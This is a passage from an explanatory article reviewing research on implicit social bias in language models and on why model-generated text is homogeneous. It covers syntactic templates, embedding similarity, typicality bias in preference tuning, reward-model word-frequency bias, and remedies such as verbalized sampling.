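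A base rate should also matter less as more information becomes available, and checking whether it does is the clearest way to tell a reasonable inference from a shortcut. In "The physician hired the secretary because she was overwhelmed with clients", the situation shows that "she" is the physician. Kotek and colleagues cite a test by Kapoor and Narayanan in which GPT-4 got 26% of such questions wrong when the right answer went against the stereotype and 8% when it agreed. GPT-3.5 got 34% and 12% wrong. The questions were probably in the models' training data, which makes the gap more striking. The association overrode information that should have settled the answer, rather than filling in for missing information as it did in the ambiguous sentences.

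### What preference tuning changes

All eight models in the study by Bai and colleagues had received preference tuning, so this tuning evidently does not remove the associations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found the same contrast in ChatGPT, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which showed little stereotyping on direct questions and a lot on indirect ones. But neither result shows how tuning affected the associations, because that requires comparing each model with its version before tuning.

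Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, argue that tuning can make implicit bias worse because a tuned model often fails to represent race internally when a text hints at it. If the model doesn't register that "black" may refer to people, it can't apply what it has learned about avoiding racism. This would explain how GPT-4 could pass the direct tests, which mention race openly, and still assign every unpleasant word to "black".

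Bai and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another way tuning could add to the problem. Any slight bias in people's choices between answers might strengthen the models' bias when comparing two people. They also found more bias in word associations in the larger models, and suggest that tuning may have erased information from small models that large ones retained.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares how models use base rates with how they rate statements that use them. In one prompt, a man and a woman have both performed surgery, and the model has to choose which is more likely to be a doctor or answer that both are equally likely. The base rate hardly matters here, because few people who aren't doctors perform surgery. In another prompt, someone says that the man is more likely to be a doctor, and the model rates how accurate, intelligent, fair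 and just the statement is. A model that rated the statement poorly but chose the man itself would have learned the norm against such judgements without applying it.

Asking a model to reconsider or to reason in writing has had mixed results. GPT-4 largely failed to notice the bias when Bai and colleagues had it check its own answers. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias in its word associations when asked the question in the title. Written reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias in the ten models that Jia and colleagues tested, but *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that it helped in some cases but not others.

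Removing the associations altogether might be undesirable. A model can recognise the stereotype in a job advertisement only if it has learned that people link nursing with women, and Bai and colleagues warn that a model with no bias on their test might be unable to detect stereotypes at all. They recommend using the word lists to find topics where a model's decisions need checking, rather than aiming for a score of zero.

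## Why generated text comes out generic

A model's bias toward common text can lead it to the wrong answer when it decodes a cipher or recalls a fact. A poem, slogan or film review has no single right answer, so a common phrase is not a mistake, and each text may be good on its own. Readers can see the sameness only when they compare many texts, as with the imaginary patients, too many of whom resembled the typical patient with their illness.

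### Repeated sentence patterns

In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) searched models' writing for syntactic templates, which are sequences of four to eight parts of speech that recur across a collection of texts. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" fit the same template, although they share almost no words. Later work examined this kind of template in questions.

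Nine models wrote summaries of film reviews, news articles and medical studies. The table shows the results for templates six words long. The last two columns correct for length, because a longer text is more likely to contain a template.

| Summaries of | Human texts with a template | Model texts with a template | Templates per word, human | Templates per word, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 89–100% | 0.040 | 0.041–0.151 |
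| News articles | 36% | 83–97% | 0.013 | 0.024–0.042 |
| Medical studies | 83% | 67–100% | 0.049 | 0.011–0.052 |

For film reviews, Shaib and colleagues report that 95% of model outputs contained a template, compared with 38% of human texts (an average across human summaries and the original reviews). The difference is smaller after correcting for length. GPT-4o used hardly more templates per word than people did, while Llama-3-70B used almost four times as many. All nine models were more repetitive than people in news summaries, but only two were in medical summaries.

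To find out where the templates came from, the researchers studied OLMo-7B because its training data are public. They listed the 50,000 most common six-word patterns in a sample of 10 billion pretraining tokens. The list contained 75% of OLMo's templates and 34% of randomly chosen non-template sequences. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, OLMo already gave the templates a higher probability than other sequences, so it did not learn them from instruction tuning.

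Part of the difference between 75% and 34% follows from the definition of a template, because a pattern that is common in English tends to recur both in a model's output and in its training data. The paper's abstract attributes the 34% figure to human-written text, but the experiment used random sequences. Templates from human summaries would have been a better comparison, because they could show whether models depend on common patterns more than people do.

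### Similar answers to open requests

Two texts can follow the same patterns and still express different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared the ideas in models' answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and chose 100 of them. They had more than 70 models answer each chosen request 50 times, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail.

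The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely pairs of these lists pointed in the same direction. Identical answers score 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

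Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a similar length. They instead measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.71 between two models doesn't show that they had the same idea.

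Some of the effect remained. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas, compared with 61% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Pairs of the original answers were therefore two to three times as likely to score above 0.8 as pairs known to differ.

The metaphors for time are easier to interpret because one can count them without embeddings. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the original answers, 90% contained a river and only 3% contained anything related to weaving. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% contained a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other requests would probably produce more variety.

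Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a thousand people might make the comparison nearly as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### Changes between 2024 and 2026

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared models released over three years and found that their outputs had become significantly less diverse, again measured with embeddings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the trend depends on the measure. They applied 25 measures of meaning, wording, grammar, layout and style to 18 models, using at least 30 answers from each model to each of 279 requests.

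For each measure, they calculated the average distance between two answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers to any of the requests. They combined these as

N = (D_random − D_different) / (D_random − D_same)

N is 1 if answers from different models are as alike as answers from one model, and 0 if they are no more alike than random answers. For overall meaning, N is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.91.

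| Measure | Distance, same model | Distance, different models | Distance, random answers | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.81 |
| Shared short phrases (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.080 | 0.404 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| Opening formula | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.12 |

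Models mostly expressed similar content in different words, and each had its own way of opening and organizing an answer. Their answers looked more alike by embedding similarity than by any other measure, but embedding similarity was a mediocre guide to what readers notice. In a test with eight people and 90 pairs of answers, ratings of similarity in meaning correlated at 0.42 with embedding similarity and 0.61 with the sentence-by-sentence measure.

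Qiu and colleagues compared models over time, using one model from each of five open-weight families for each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, but answers from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed. The embedding distance between models fell by 10%, which agrees with the trend Patel and colleagues found, while the sentence-by-sentence distance rose by 9.6%.

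Someone who asks one model for ten ideas may therefore get less variety than in 2024. Asking several models helps more than the embeddings suggest. The researchers tested small or lightweight models and switched off reasoning where they could, so the largest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

### Overused words in published papers

Words that language models overuse have become common enough to change the vocabulary of science. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) looked for words that were unusually frequent in a particular year. Before chatbots, a word could become unusually frequent because of a new research topic, as "mitogenome" did in 2016.

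*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) examined changes in word frequency in the full text of open-access biomedical papers. It estimates that by the end of 2025, 89% of papers contained an excess of vocabulary associated with language models. The estimate includes papers in which a model only helped with the wording, so it isn't the share of papers written by models. Some authors may also have picked up the words from other papers.

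### Training text and decoding

The simplest explanation for the sameness is that models repeat whatever is most common in their training text. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) offers some evidence for this from base models, which have had only pretraining. When a prompt began "Here is a metaphor about time", the answers varied, with time compared to a rubber band or a worm, for example. When the researchers added "Sure! Happy to help." at the start, the base version of Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. OLMo 3 compared it to a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen3 did so in 76%.

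Those three words and the greeting before them contain nothing about time, so the preference for river or thief metaphors must have come from pretraining. But recent pretraining text may include answers written by earlier chatbots, and the opening could have prompted the base models to imitate them.

Fortier and colleagues also tried to teach Llama a new metaphor. They added "Time is a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon" to a set of just under 1,000 instruction-tuning examples. When asked for a metaphor about time in exactly the same words, the tuned model never mentioned a sandwich and still chose a river 48% of the time. It learned the sandwich metaphor only when the researchers included five to seven copies. By contrast, adding a single river example strongly increased the number of river metaphors it produced.

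But models do not simply favour the most common pattern. Recent models often write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias, although the name is uncommon in literature and on the web. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) searched the 78,958 stories that OLMo 3 was trained on after pretraining and found that only 3,053, about 4%, contained any of 11 unusual words typical of these stories. Some later step must have given this small group of stories its large influence. The paper suggests that training may favour them because they are so inoffensive, but leaves testing this to future work. Fortier and colleagues likewise found in a preliminary analysis that frequency in the pretraining text alone did not predict which metaphor a model would favour.

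Decoding is the procedure that picks each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a word with a probability of 0.4 appears every time if all the alternatives are at 0.3 or below. Most chatbots instead draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, with two common adjustments. Top-p sampling excludes the least probable tokens. Temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, which favours common words, while a temperature above 1 makes rare words more likely.

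Decoding settings can narrow the output, but they aren't the main cause of the sameness. Jiang and colleagues got very similar answers even at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and with only the least probable tenth of the choices excluded. Shaib and colleagues tried eight combinations of settings on OLMo's film summaries, and the share containing a template stayed between 95.8% and 97.8%. In *SimpleStrat*, a presentation on diverse generation, a model asked to play rock, paper, scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. If rock has a probability of 0.99, random sampling will nearly always produce it.

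### The typicality argument

Models' output becomes less varied during the training that turns them into chatbots. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model, continue poems at different stages of its training. The diversity of its answers, measured as 1 minus their average similarity, fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference tuning.

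They propose that much of the loss comes from the people who compare answers for preference tuning. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward for an answer y has two parts:

reward(y) = quality(y) + α ln p₀(y)

Here p₀(y) is the probability the base model assigns to the answer, which measures how typical the text is. The constant α is the size of the bonus for typical text.

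Preference tuning raises this reward, with β again as the constant that limits how far it can move the model. The best solution is known to be

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(reward(y)/β)

Putting the reward into this formula turns the bonus into an extra power of p₀, because e^((α/β) ln p₀) equals p₀^(α/β). The result is

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality(y)/β)

Tuning therefore raises the original probabilities to a power above 1 and then reweights them by quality. When several answers are equally good, only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose three such answers have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and α equals β, which makes the power 2. The squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives new probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11.

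The next table adds a higher power, and a case in which answer C is better than the others and quality triples its weight.

| Case | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Equal quality, power 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Equal quality, power 4 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| C is better, no bonus (power 1) | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| C is better, power 2 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

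Tuning would make the best answer the most probable one, but the bonus keeps the familiar answer ahead even though it is worse. Squaring the probabilities has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, but on whole answers instead of single tokens. Users can't simply reverse it by raising the temperature, because that would also make nonsense more probable within each sentence.

To test whether α is above zero, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a data set that rates correctness and helpfulness separately. The two answers in each pair were equally correct, but raters tended to find the more typical one more helpful. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. These values don't give the power directly, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability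 of the whole answer.

Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clearly written answer is likely to be more predictable and more helpful than a clumsy one, so part of α may be a reasonable preference for clarity. The argument also can't explain the whole loss of variety. Tulu lost about 25 of the 35 points during instruction tuning, before it had learned from any comparisons. Some of that drop may come from having to prompt a base model differently, but Fortier and colleagues also found strong similarity in four models straight after instruction tuning.

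Other evidence conflicts on which stage of training reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which instruction tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. Differences in training data may explain the disagreement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 versions of OLMo 3 on 15 tasks and found that the same training method reduced diversity by different amounts depending on the data. Preference tuning probably strengthens a model's existing tendencies, by an amount that varies between models.

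Tuning can also remove a habit. Many readers take em dashes as a sign of generated text, and *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) measured how often models use them and how easily the habit can be suppressed. Under suppression, DeepSeek V3 still used em dashes about 28 times as often as Claude Opus 4.6, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped using them. Llama used none with or without suppression. The models' pretraining texts probably overlap a great deal, so the paper attributes most of the difference to later training.

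### Reward models and common words

A reward model that favours common words should affect tuning in a similar way to the raters' own bias. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested ten open reward models with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They had each model score every token in its vocabulary, up to 256,000, as an answer, and compared the scores with how common the words are in English. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

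Positive words are more common than negative ones and are also better answers to a question about the greatest thing, so the researchers repeated the analysis controlling for how positive or negative each word is. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to more common words.

| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
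| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

The control removed most of the effect for "best", so the models had mainly favoured positive words in that case. The effect remained for "worst", where a preference for positive words can't explain high scores. Most reward models therefore seem to have some bias towards common words, but its size depends on the question. Christian and colleagues suggest the bias comes from the pretrained models on which developers build reward models. The study used one-word answers, which are very different from the long ones reward models normally score, and did not test whether the bias affects long answers too.

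Models that judge writing may also favour predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research which found that models that seemed to prefer their own writing in fact preferred text they could easily predict, whoever had written it. Many studies use a model to check that more varied text is still good, so original text may get lower scores in them.

### Remedies and their costs

If tuning has made a model favour one answer, asking for several can bring back others. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They expect the most typical reply to such a request to be a varied set that resembles what the model learned in pretraining. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of ordinary requests. After preference tuning, Tulu kept 66.8% of its base model's diversity with the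 method and 23.8% without it.

People also noticed the difference. They rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for five answers produced nearly all of the gain, and asking for their probabilities as well added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many right answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the right answers when asked for a list of up to 100, and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them.

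Asking for five answers produces more text, and someone has to choose among them. Quality also fell in the smaller models Zhang and colleagues tested, although a version with step-by-step reasoning improved it in larger ones. The method is also useful beyond creative writing. The researchers had models write 1,000 mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on them. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the smaller models' average test score from 32.8% to 30.6%, while training on problems from a version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

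Changing the sampling settings is easier but less effective. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a study in which higher temperature was linked only weakly to novelty and more strongly to incoherence. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, which excludes more tokens when the model is confident, at a temperature of 2. Near-identical answers became rarer, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7. They see this as a reason to work on training too. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that one setting's failure proves little about other methods, especially since ratings collected by min-p's developers show no gain in diversity.

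Schaeffer and colleagues instead reworded the request. In the most effective version, the model had to write as a poet known for startling images. This more than tripled one measure of the embeddings' spread, from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. With the strongest rewordings, a labelling model could not identify the main idea in 39% to 45% of answers, up from 20%. Some of the extra variety may therefore have been vagueness, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

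*SimpleStrat* uses stratified sampling, which divides the possible answers into groups and draws from each. For a request to name a US state, the groups might be regions of the country. *SimpleStrat* reports up to five times better coverage. The method is harder to apply to a poem, because nobody has a list of the possible kinds of poem.

Training for diversity would spare users this work. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats both too little variety and too much as faults to correct. This is sensible, because a model can always become more varied by giving worse answers. But the failure of the sandwich metaphor suggests that adding a few unusual examples to the training data will not be enough.

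Text can also score higher on diversity while covering a narrower range of ideas. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared teaching suggestions written by models with those written by people. In some cases, asking the models for diversity or training them further raised their diversity scores but concentrated their suggestions even more on practices they already overused. For instance, ten differently worded suggestions to hold a class discussion could score well but give a teacher only one idea.

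### Plain text and unreasoned text

Readers often want conventional text. Of the medical summaries written by people, 83% contained a template, close to the models' average of 88%, because reviews of medical evidence follow a fixed form. A doctor who knows the form can quickly find the size of an effect, and an original sentence structure would slow them down. Conventional forms also help readers of contracts, recipes and most emails. For a single reader, "time is a river" may be the best metaphor, since everyone understands it.

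Sameness does more harm when a request calls for variety, as in brainstorming, or when many people rely on the same few models. Even then, the problem is the narrow range of answers, not the reasoning in any one of them. For example, a proof can be correct even if every line uses standard mathematical phrases, and an unusual metaphor may involve no reasoning.

Templates, embeddings and word counts can't distinguish plain writing from writing that ignores the facts, because they measure how similar texts are. Telling the two apart requires changing a fact the text should depend on, like the time of posting in the parcel example. Suppose a model summarises three trials of a drug and concludes that the drug is promising but needs further research. A researcher could reverse the results, so that patients on the drug did worse, and change nothing else. If the new summary warns against the drug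 in the same stock phrases, the writing is plain but the conclusion depends on the evidence. If it still calls the drug promising, the conclusion came from the usual wording of such summaries. Changing only the name of the hospital that ran a trial should not change the conclusion.

For a film summary, one could replace enthusiastic reviews with scathing ones. For a metaphor, one could specify a purpose, such as describing time to someone who is waiting for a test result and feels that time has stopped. A steadily flowing river would then be a poor metaphor, even though it is common.
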